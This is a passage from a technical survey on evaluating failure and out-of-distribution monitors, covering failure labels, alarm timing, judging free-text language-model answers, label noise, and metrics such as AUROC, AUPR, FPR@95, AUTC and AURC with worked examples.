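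Whether an image is labelled a failure depends heavily on how many objects it contains. If a detector misses each object independently with probability m, an image with k objects is a failure with probability 1 − (1 − m)^k. For m = 0.1, that probability is 0.10 with one object and 0.65 with ten, so a monitor could score well by raising alarms on crowded scenes. Labelling each object separately avoids this problem, but a missed car has no box for a monitor to reject, so an alarm for it has to cover the whole image or a region of it.

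Some missed objects also matter much more than others. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, scored monitors under two labels. The first counted any missed object as a failure, and the second only misses that could make the car hit a stopped car ahead. The failure rate was about 0.4 under the first label and about 0.005 under the second. Their own monitor, which learns readable rules about conditions such as weather and brightness, raised alarms on 3.2% of images in both tests. About 55% of these alarms were justified under the first label and none under the second.

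The second result is weak evidence against the monitor. At a failure rate of 0.005, that test set has only about a dozen hazardous images. The monitor caught 4% of the failures under the first label, and at that rate it would most likely catch none of a dozen. A narrow label can be closer to what matters for safety, but it needs a much larger test set.

### How early an alarm may come

Salvi and colleagues also describe a failure that spans several images. The car's tracking software drops a vehicle only after missing it in nine consecutive images. They calculate that five more misses then lead to a crash. At their assumed rate of ten images a second, all 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. Scoring with single-image labels gives an alarm on the fourteenth miss the same credit as one on the second, although only the earlier alarm could prevent the crash.

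Suppose a camera records a one-minute drive at ten frames a second, and the base model fails from second 40 to second 42. A monitor raises alarms from 10.0 to 10.3 seconds, from 25 to 28 and from 37 to 41. In a frame-by-frame count, the monitor detects 10 of the 20 failure frames and raises false alarms on 63 of the other 580. But 30 of those 63 frames belong to the third alarm, which gives three seconds of warning before the failure.

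The evaluator can instead count events, and accept an alarm if it starts within a set window before the failure. A sensible window might run from five seconds to one second before the failure. The later limit gives the fallback time to act, and the earlier limit excludes unrelated alarms. With this window, the monitor detects the one failure and raises two false alarms. If the window reaches back 20 seconds, the alarm at second 25 also counts as correct, although it ended 12 seconds before the failure began.

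A long window also rewards luck. If a monitor raises alarms at random at an average rate λ, the chance that at least one starts in a window of length w is

1 − e^(−λw).

If a monitor raises alarms at random, averaging two a minute, the chance that at least one falls within a given four-second window is 12%. For a 30-second window, it is 63%. The evaluator should therefore set the window length before looking at the alarms, based on the time the fallback needs, and compare the monitor with random alarms at the same rate.

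Counting overlapping windows as separate results makes a detection rate look more precise than it is. Many monitors compute a score from the last few seconds of data and update it at every frame. If each score covers 50 frames, a failure that lasts 20 frames falls at least partly inside 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 windows. A monitor that catches nine of ten such failures could then report 621 detections out of 690. Treating the windows as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about 0.88 to 0.92, while counting the ten failures gives about 0.60 to 0.98. Counting windows also gives long failures more weight than short ones, which may not reflect how dangerous they are.

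Counting events also requires a rule for duration. In the example, the false alarms of 0.3 and 3 seconds each count once, although the second interrupts the drive for ten times as long. An alarm that flickers on and off could count dozens of times. Merging consecutive alarms into one event only partly helps, because an alarm that never stops would then count as a single alarm and cover every failure. It is better to report both the number of false alarms per hour and the share of normal operation they take up. In the example, the two false alarms take up 3.3 of the 58 normal seconds, or about 6%.

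### When elapsed time looks like skill

Timing can also distort a score that uses no alarm window. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight monitors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that a trained controller lands by firing its engines. In each run of up to 500 steps, a fault such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine began at step 166, and every step from then on counted as a failure. This labelling is a form of shift label, since it records whether a fault is present, not whether the landing goes badly.

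Under this label, all failures come late in a run and all non-failures come early. A monitor score that rises during a landing will therefore separate the two groups without detecting any fault. To measure this effect, the researchers applied the same labels to undisturbed runs, which contained no faults. A monitor unaffected by elapsed time should have had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these runs. One monitor, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, reached 0.812. Five others had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The remaining two were below 0.5, so elapsed time lowered their AUROC.

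Matched-time evaluation controls for elapsed time by pairing each faulty run with a clean run that has the same random seed. The experiment compared the faulty runs' scores after step 166 with the clean runs' scores from the same steps. With this method, the trajectory monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so almost all its apparent performance came from elapsed time. The AUROC of the best monitor, which checks each new state against a prediction from the previous state and action, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

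Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the AUROC on undisturbed runs from the original AUROC and adds 0.5. They treat it only as a diagnostic. If a monitor scores 0.68 on undisturbed runs, its corrected score would be 0.82 even if it detected faults perfectly.

Matching also has limits. A stuck engine changes the lander's path, so the two runs may eventually be in quite different situations, and the comparison then includes the fault's consequences as well as the fault itself. The method also needs clean runs that last long enough. In the *RESCUE* robot data, failed attempts always ran to the time limit, so an evaluator could compare them with successful ones only at steps that both reached.

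Matched-time AUROC does not measure how quickly a monitor raises an alarm. The best monitor took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to a set of clean data. Another monitor took 49 steps. A short delay does not show that a monitor works well either, since one that always raises an alarm has no delay. For one fault, the fastest monitor had a matched-time AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

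The fault label was also imprecise for some faults. One fault grew gradually over 200 steps, so the first steps labelled as failures were almost normal. Another altered the lander's motion only when the main engine fired, but all later steps counted as failures. The best monitor's score on that fault was 0.636, the lowest top score for any of the nine faults, and the imprecise label may partly explain it.

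### Judging free-text answers

To label a language model's answer as right or wrong, evaluators usually compare it with a reference answer. A common method, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has c words, the answer n words and the reference r words, the usual score is

F1 = 2c / (n + r).

The evaluator counts the answer as correct if the score reaches a cut-off, for example 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as wrong. At this cut-off, no answer of six or more words can pass when the reference is a single word. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "Justin Trudeau", the answer "Pierre Trudeau" scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

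*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this label with the verdicts of a model judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer. The next table gives the AUROC of six monitors applied to Mistral, a small open model, as it answered questions people had typed into Google.

| Monitor score | Word overlap | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (variety in the model's internal features) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
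| EigenScore (spread of those features over several answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning over several answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet (another measure of internal features) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. Perplexity lost the most, falling 31% from its original score. The paper gives the drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. The judge sometimes raised scores instead, as with a Llama model on trivia questions, where semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

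Answer length explains much of the difference. Word overlap tends to mark long answers as wrong, and some monitors give long answers higher scores. For Mistral, eRank correlated with length at 0.80. Repeating sentences in the model's answers, which added no new facts, raised one AUROC under the word-overlap label from 0.852 to 0.964.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem across eight kinds of monitor, seven ways of judging correctness, four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive under most word-overlap labels but came last under model judges. *The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful. Even with a judge's labels, the average length of several Mistral answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. The prompts may explain part of the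 difference between the papers, since Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary.

Evaluators can also easily make a monitor look better by choosing the label that favours it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, looked for the label that most favoured each method. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of tests when they averaged over several judges, and in 44.4% when they picked its best label. They also found that a widely used implementation of BLEU, another word-overlap score, returned zero if either text had fewer than four words, and most of the reference answers had only one or two.

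Model judges generally do best when scoring methods are checked against human judgement. Santilli and colleagues collected four human annotations for each of 450 answers and found that model judges agreed with people best. In *The Illusion of Progress*, people confirmed 74% of the judge's "wrong" verdicts but only 40% of those from word overlap. The 200 answers checked were chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages do not describe typical answers. *HALP* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers from models that process images and text.

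*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) is more favourable to word overlap. In a small check by one person, ROUGE-L and a model judge were both suitable for short answers, while long answers were much harder to judge. But this check covered only which of two answers was better, so it did not test the cut-off that turns a score into a label. Santilli and colleagues identified that cut-off as a major source of error. A model judge seems the better default for short answers, provided the evaluator checks it against human judgements on the task at hand.

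### How wrong labels bias the results

Even good judges and annotators make mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to the monitor score, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of predictions labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of labelled failures that really are failures. A result that Santilli and colleagues derived then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

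Ielanskyi and colleagues give the special case in which failures and non-failures are equally common and a share p of labels is flipped at random. The factor a + b − 1 then equals 1 − 2p. With 5% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.86.

Labelling errors distort the results much more when failures are rare. Suppose a test has 2,000 predictions, of which 100 are failures, and the annotator mislabels 5% of the failures and 5% of the correct predictions. The labelled failures then consist of 95 real failures and 95 correct predictions, so b is 0.5, and a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.70. A monitor with a true detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would appear to detect only half of the failures, while its measured false-alarm rate would barely change.

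Random labelling mistakes usually leave the ranking of monitors intact, since they shrink every AUROC by the same factor. Mistakes related to the monitor's score are more dangerous. If the labels wrongly mark as failures the same predictions that a monitor scores as suspicious, its AUROC is too high, as with word overlap and long answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one language model as both the judge and part of the monitor could inflate AUROC in this way. If the labels wrongly mark as failures predictions that the monitor scores as safe, its AUROC is too low. AURC, a metric discussed later, is especially sensitive to these confident but only apparent errors.

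Box labels have a similar weakness. If an annotator places the box for a distant car 20 pixels wide four pixels to one side, the IoU of a perfect prediction can fall to 0.67, which counts as a failure at a cut-off of 0.7. For a car 200 pixels wide, the same error leaves an IoU of 0.96. A monitor that raises alarms on small objects could therefore be credited with detecting failures that are really annotation errors.

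An evaluator can correct random labelling mistakes by combining several annotators' labels before scoring the monitor. If three independent annotators are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. In the test with 100 failures, this would raise the measured AUROC from 0.70 to 0.85. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead compute an AUROC for each judge and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. However, averaging does not correct the bias towards 0.5. Neither method corrects mistakes that all the judges share.

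A wrong reference answer is one such mistake. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 trivia questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. For a question about what kodkods, margays and caracals are, the reference answer was "(Wild) at", probably a damaged copy of "wild cat". Another question asked who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year". More annotators would not necessarily find such faults. Santilli and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference. Looking at where judges disagree takes little effort and can find questions that need a new reference.

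Deleting every disputed case is riskier, because some are difficult rather than faulty, and a monitor may be most useful on those. An evaluator can correct the faulty references, keep the difficult cases and report results with and without them.

Some tasks can be scored without a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems, where unit tests check the answer, and writing tasks with constraints that software can verify. On the writing tasks, only the largest judges, given a specially adapted prompt, produced a ranking of the monitors that correlated with the ranking from the software check.

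## Scores over all thresholds: AUROC, AUPR and their relatives

If each input has a failure label, an evaluator can count a monitor's detections and false alarms at any threshold. But a monitor's designer often does not know which threshold its users will need, and a badly chosen one can make a good monitor look useless. Researchers therefore mostly compare monitors with metrics that cover all thresholds, most commonly AUROC. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) briefly reviewed the OOD literature and found no paper that omitted it.

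### A ROC curve from ten scores

Suppose a monitor scores ten predictions, four of which are failures. The table sorts them from most to least suspicious. Each row shows the rates when the threshold is set at that row's score, so the prediction in that row and all those above it raise alarms.

| Monitor score | Failure? | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
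| 0.90 | yes | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | no | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | no | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | no | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It starts at the bottom left, where nothing raises an alarm. As the threshold moves down the table, the curve rises by 1/4 at each failure and moves right by 1/6 at each non-failure, ending at the top right, where everything raises an alarm. AUROC is the area under this curve. A perfect monitor ranks all failures first, which gives an area of 1. Random scores follow the diagonal on average, which gives 0.5.

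Each step to the right adds a strip 1/6 wide, as high as the detection rate at that step:

AUROC = (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.83.

The height of a strip is also the share of failures that rank above that non-failure. The average height is therefore the share of pairs, each with one failure and one non-failure, in which the failure has the higher score. Here that is 20 pairs out of 24. Writing S⁺ for the score of a randomly chosen failure and S⁻ for that of a randomly chosen non-failure,

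AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses this form, with half credit for ties. When failures are wrong predictions, the result is the failure AUROC.

Ties matter most for monitors that output only yes or no. In detecting errors, monitor B from the road-sign example has a detection rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If its two outputs are its only scores, 63% of pairs are in the right order and 34% are tied, so its AUROC is 0.80, counting each tie as half. Software that lists the failures first within each tie would give 0.97, and software that lists them last would give 0.63.

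AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all ten scores in the table changes the threshold for each row but not which predictions raise alarms, so the curve stays the same. An evaluator can therefore compare a distance in feature space with a softmax confidence, although the two have different units. It also means AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the scores of failures and non-failures are.

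### Precision, recall and the failure rate

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, also called recall. AUPR is the area under this curve. Evaluators often estimate it by average precision, the mean of the precision values in the rows with failures. In the example, this is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83. A random score has an expected AUPR of about the failure rate, here 0.40, while its expected AUROC is 0.5 at any failure rate.

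Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that straight lines correctly interpolate between points on a ROC curve but not on a precision-recall curve. If an engineer keeps monitor B's alarms and adds random alarms on half of the predictions it accepts, the detection rate rises to 0.85 and the false-alarm rate to 0.55. Precision is then 0.28 when 20% of predictions fail. A straight line on the precision-recall plot from B's point to the point where every prediction raises an alarm would give a precision of 0.42 at that detection rate.

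Because precision depends on the failure rate, the precision-recall curve moves when failures become rarer. B's precision is 0.64 when 20% of predictions fail and 0.125 when 2% do, but its point on the ROC curve does not move. Similarly, replacing each non-failure in the ten-score table with ten predictions that have the same score leaves AUROC at 0.83 but lowers average precision to 0.59.

This makes AUPR hard to compare between test sets. In one of the three medical benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD*, the average shifted or OOD dataset has 25,350 images and the familiar test set has 427. A random score would have an AUPR of about 0.98 with the OOD images as positive and 0.02 with the familiar ones as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* combines the two values in a harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. But a random score would still get about 0.03 on this benchmark and 0.36 on another, where the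 average OOD set is only 3.3 times as large as the familiar one. The mix also differs from that in a hospital, where most images are familiar.

### The dispute over rare failures

Many researchers conclude that AUPR is the better metric when failures are rare. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection in graphs, warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic in that case. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) recommends AUPR for predicting missing links in networks, where true links are rare.

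Saito and Rehmsmeier compared AUROC with AUPR using simulated classifiers. Two of them had the same AUROC of 0.8, but the first ranked more of the positives at the very top. The second raised 160 false alarms to find 500 of 1,000 positives among 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives it raised 1,600, so only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. Its ROC curve looked the same in both cases, but its AUPR fell along with its precision. AUPR was also higher for the classifier that ranked more positives at the top.

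They found a similar contrast in real data from programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes. The test set had 111 of these genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC (0.886) but an AUPR of only 0.054, while MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPR of 0.106. A biologist who could check only the top candidates might well prefer MiRFinder, but should expect many false leads from either program.

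Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that AUROC is not inflated. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on data with 50%, 10% and 1% positives. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same, and so did the order of the classifiers, while AUPR changed drastically. Neither subtracting the random baseline from AUPR nor dividing by it removed the effect, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of the curve. To compare classifiers at the top of the ranking, they recommend a partial AUROC, the area up to a chosen false-alarm rate such as 0.1. It separated two classifiers with the same full AUROC and did not change with the share of positives.

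McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Put the threshold at the score s of a failure. Let F(s) be the resulting false-alarm rate, A(s) the share of all inputs that raise an alarm, and π the failure rate. Averaging over all failures,

AUROC = 1 − average of F(s);

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(s)/A(s).

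A(s) is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there reduce AUPR more than false alarms lower down. In the ten-score table, two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order: 0.80 and 0.70, and 0.50 and 0.40. Correcting either pair raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88. Correcting the upper pair raises average precision from 0.83 to 0.89, but correcting the lower one raises it only to 0.85.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when missing a positive is very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the positives most at risk of being missed have low scores. AUPR suits cases where false alarms are expensive, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests that cost a lot. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPR is better for imbalanced data, of which 167 cited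 nothing for the claim and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

AUPR can also favour groups of inputs in which positives are common. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Repeatedly choosing the change that gave the best AUPR improved the ranking within the 5% group and could make it worse within the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved both. A car's monitor tuned for AUPR might similarly get better at night, when the base model fails often, and worse during the day. The evidence from real datasets was weaker, and results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives.

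The general claim for AUPR does not hold up, but full AUROC is not always a good substitute. Half of the ROC plot lies at false-alarm rates above 0.5, where a road-sign monitor would reject most of the correct readings. If two ROC curves cross, the one with the larger area may be worse at every false-alarm rate a driver would tolerate. *Resolving power* (2023) restates a result that AUROC and AUPR rank two classifiers the same way when one curve lies on or above the other throughout, so the two metrics can disagree only when the curves cross. An evaluator who knows roughly how many false alarms are acceptable should use the partial AUROC up to that rate. If the failure rate in use is also known, the evaluator can calculate the precision at a given operating point, which is more useful than an AUPR from a test set with a different proportion of failures. AUROC also implicitly assumes a relative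 severity for the two types of error, as discussed later.

### FPR at 95% TPR

FPR@95 describes a single point on the ROC curve. It is a false-alarm rate if OOD inputs are the positive class, but a miss rate if familiar inputs are. The choice of positive class can reverse the ranking of two monitors, as an invented example shows.

| | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate when the detection rate is 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
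| Detection rate when the false-alarm rate is 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| FPR@95 with OOD inputs as positive | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| FPR@95 with familiar inputs as positive | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Whether P or Q is better depends on the convention, even with the same scores on the same inputs. Both conventions are still in use. *MorphSNN* (2026) reports the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports the share of OOD inputs that raise no alarm. *GOLD* (2025) defines FPR95 one way and explains it the other way in the same paragraph.

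The conventions also differ in whether an engineer could set the threshold before deployment. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs requires only familiar data, which the engineer has. Detecting 95% of OOD inputs requires the OOD inputs themselves, so the evaluator has to set the threshold on the test data, and usually sets a new one for each OOD dataset. FPR95 therefore still depends on a threshold, chosen by fixing a rate instead of a score, although *What Information Matters?* calls the metric threshold-independent.

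A related metric, detection error, also has two definitions. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* averages the two error rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Even a perfect score has a detection error of 2.5% under this definition, because the threshold still rejects 5% of familiar inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* uses the lowest value of this average over all thresholds, which is zero for a perfect score.

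### Equal AUROC, different separation

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues objected that none of these metrics shows how sensitive a monitor is to its threshold. They simulated the scores of nine OOD detectors, in three groups of three. Within each group, the AUROC values matched to four decimal places. AUROC was perfect in the first group, above 95% in the second and almost 85% in the third.

In the top row, detector 1 left a wide gap between the scores of familiar and OOD inputs, so any threshold in the gap separated them perfectly. Detector 2 also ranked every input correctly but left hardly any gap, so a small error in the threshold would have caused many mistakes. Both detectors scored the same on every standard metric. In the middle row, detector 4 had a similar weakness, and the only standard metric that reflected this weakness was the share of OOD inputs missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.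 In the bottom row, detector 7 spread its scores for familiar inputs evenly over the whole range. The researchers considered this undesirable, yet detector 7 had the best AUPR in its row when OOD inputs were the positive class.

They proposed a new metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, the evaluator plots the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold. With AUFPR and AUFNR as the areas under these two curves,

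AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2.

A lower AUTC is better. It is 0 if every familiar input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1, and 0.5 for a random score. Of the nine detectors, Detectors 1 and 6 clearly had the best values. Detector 4 had the worst, although its AUROC was above 95%.

The researchers then compared two real methods on CIFAR-10 image classification. ODIN adjusts a trained network's outputs and slightly alters each image before computing the softmax confidence. SNGP trains a network to preserve distances between inputs and adds an output layer that estimates uncertainty. The table gives percentages, and misses are OOD images accepted at a threshold that gives 5% false alarms.

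| | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN: AUROC | 99.1 | 97.9 | 89.9 |
| ODIN: AUTC | 33.6 | 35.2 | 40.4 |
| ODIN: misses | 4.3 | 11.4 | 50.9 |
| SNGP: AUROC | 97.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| SNGP: AUTC | 26.4 | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| SNGP: misses | 14.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN on all three OOD datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, however, SNGP misses more than three times as many images as ODIN at the same false-alarm rate, and AUROC correctly ranks ODIN higher on that dataset.

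Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried a threshold set on a separate OOD dataset, CIFAR-100. ODIN's misses on SVHN fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, while its false alarms rose from 5.0% to 19.6%. For each method, the misses changed most on the dataset with the worst AUTC, which the researchers took as support for the metric. That dataset also had the method's worst AUROC, so the experiment does not show that AUTC adds anything beyond AUROC. They left open whether better separation makes detection more robust. Their advice to use one threshold for all OOD datasets is sound either way, because thresholds often fail to transfer to new data.

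### Whether rescaling alone can improve AUTC

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list three limits of AUTC. It gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, so they suggest reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by severity. It can conflict with calibration, under which a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the input is OOD. It is also sensitive to transformations of the scores.

A simpler form of the metric shows how serious this sensitivity is. A familiar input with a score of 0.3 raises an alarm at every threshold up to 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the area under its curve. AUFPR is therefore the average score of familiar inputs, and AUFNR is one minus the average score of OOD inputs:

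AUTC = ½ (1 + average familiar score − average OOD score).

With failures in place of OOD inputs, the scores in the ten-score table average 0.74 for failures and 0.42 for non-failures, so AUTC is 0.34. Replacing the top four scores with 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and the other six with 0.06 down to 0.01, improves AUTC to 0.22, although the order is unchanged and AUROC is still 0.83. Dividing the original scores by ten worsens AUTC to 0.48. The monitor can produce the same sets of alarms in all three cases.

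Rescaling the scores can lower AUTC almost to the lowest average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at any single threshold, which is 0.21 in this example. That average is the detection error in its second sense, so a designer who rescales the scores to suit AUTC ends up with an existing metric. In the real comparison, a threshold chosen for Tiny ImageNet gives ODIN a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 4.7% each. A steep rescaling around that threshold would cut ODIN's AUTC from 33.6% to about 4.7%. Doing the same for SNGP would bring its AUTC to about 8.4%, which would put ODIN ahead.

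Rescaling widens the gap between the scores but does not make the monitor more tolerant of new data. If fog raises a familiar image's score above the old threshold, it also raises the rescaled score above the new one. AUTC is informative only when the scale of the scores has a fixed meaning, for example when an engineer has to set a threshold by hand in those units. Plots of the two error rates against the threshold are still useful for seeing how quickly performance changes.

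### What the benchmarks report

The main OOD benchmarks still use the older metrics. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 in OpenOOD v1.5, and AUROC is the standard metric on its online leaderboard, according to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025). *OpenMIBOOD* uses the same three, with AUROC as the main one. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROC and FPR95 on four standard image benchmarks, and *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls these two the most widely used. AUTC does appear in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding.

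For their simulated spacecraft, Mittag and colleagues also report matched-time AUROC, AUPR and FPR at 95%. Matching gives equal numbers of faulty and clean scores, so a random monitor would have an AUPR of about 0.5. AUROC and AUPR can still disagree. A monitor that adds up deviations over time had an average AUROC of 0.495, slightly worse than chance, but an AUPR of 0.556. The trajectory monitor had a higher AUROC (0.539) but a lower AUPR (0.530).

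In object detection, all of these metrics can leave out the most important failures. A monitor that scores predicted boxes has no score for an unfamiliar object that the detector missed, so the ranking excludes it. A detector that misses most unfamiliar objects could still have an excellent AUROC on the few it boxes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for unfamiliar objects, therefore adds metrics that count missed objects, using a box overlap of 0.5 to decide whether the detector found one.

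## Error rate among accepted predictions: risk-coverage metrics

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks failures, but people who rely on a model's accepted predictions also need to know how many are wrong. A mediocre monitor on a very accurate classifier can accept fewer errors than an excellent monitor on a poor classifier. Researchers in selective classification therefore measure the error rate among accepted predictions and plot it against coverage, the fraction of predictions accepted. They usually define a failure as a wrong prediction and treat all errors as equally serious.

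### Two ways to count accepted errors

An evaluator can divide the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions or by the number of all inputs:

selective risk = FN / (FN + TN);

generalized risk = FN / n.

The next table gives both for the three road-sign monitors.

| | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
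| Accepted errors | 200 | 82 | 60 | 20 |
| Selective risk | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
| Generalized risk | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.020 |

A and B have the same coverage, so the two kinds of risk rank them in the same order, with B lower. C has the lowest risk of both kinds, but it rejects 43% of the predictions.

Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. It also equals π(1 − D), the failure rate times the share of failures that the monitor misses. Raising more alarms therefore never increases it, even if the monitor picks them at random. A monitor that rejects a random half of the road signs leaves selective risk at 0.20 but halves generalized risk to 0.10. A monitor that rejects everything has a generalized risk of zero. Generalized risk at a single threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage.

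Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the two risks suit different purposes. A patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is the selective risk at the system's threshold. A researcher comparing methods over many thresholds does not yet know which predictions the system will accept. For this comparison, they recommend generalized risk, the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted.

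Papers often report selective risk at one coverage, such as 70%. To guarantee a maximum selective risk in use, an engineer must choose the threshold on separate data (discussed later).

### Averaging over all levels of coverage

The most common summary of the whole trade-off is AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the n test predictions from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and averages the selective risk after each step. If E(t) is the number of errors among the t most confident predictions,

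AURC = (1/n) × Σ E(t)/t, summed from t = 1 to n.

A lower value is better. AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed, is the area under the curve of generalized risk instead.

Suppose two systems, S and T, each make ten predictions and get two wrong. S's errors are its most confident and least confident predictions, while T's are its fifth and sixth most confident.

| Predictions accepted | S: selective risk | S: generalized risk | T: selective risk | T: generalized risk |
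|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

AURC, the average selective risk, is 0.303 for S and 0.149 for T. For AUGRC, the evaluator starts the curve at zero coverage and zero risk and joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule). The area under this curve is 0.10 for both systems.

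Both systems have an accuracy of 0.8 and a failure AUROC of 0.5, so by AUROC neither confidence score is better than chance. In S, one error ranks below all eight correct predictions and the other above all eight, so half of the 16 pairs are in the right order. In T, each error ranks below four of the eight correct predictions, which also puts half the pairs in the right order. With a random order, the expected selective risk would equal the error rate at every coverage, so the expected AURC would be 0.20. By AURC, S is much worse than a random order and T is better.

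Two variants of AURC try to remove the effect of the base model's accuracy. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect order, in which all the errors come last. With two errors in ten predictions, a perfect order has an AURC of 0.031, so excess AURC is 0.272 for S and 0.118 for T. Normalized AURC divides this excess by the excess of an uninformative score:

normalized AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (error rate − perfect AURC).

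The result is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for an uninformative score. It is 1.61 for S and 0.70 for T.

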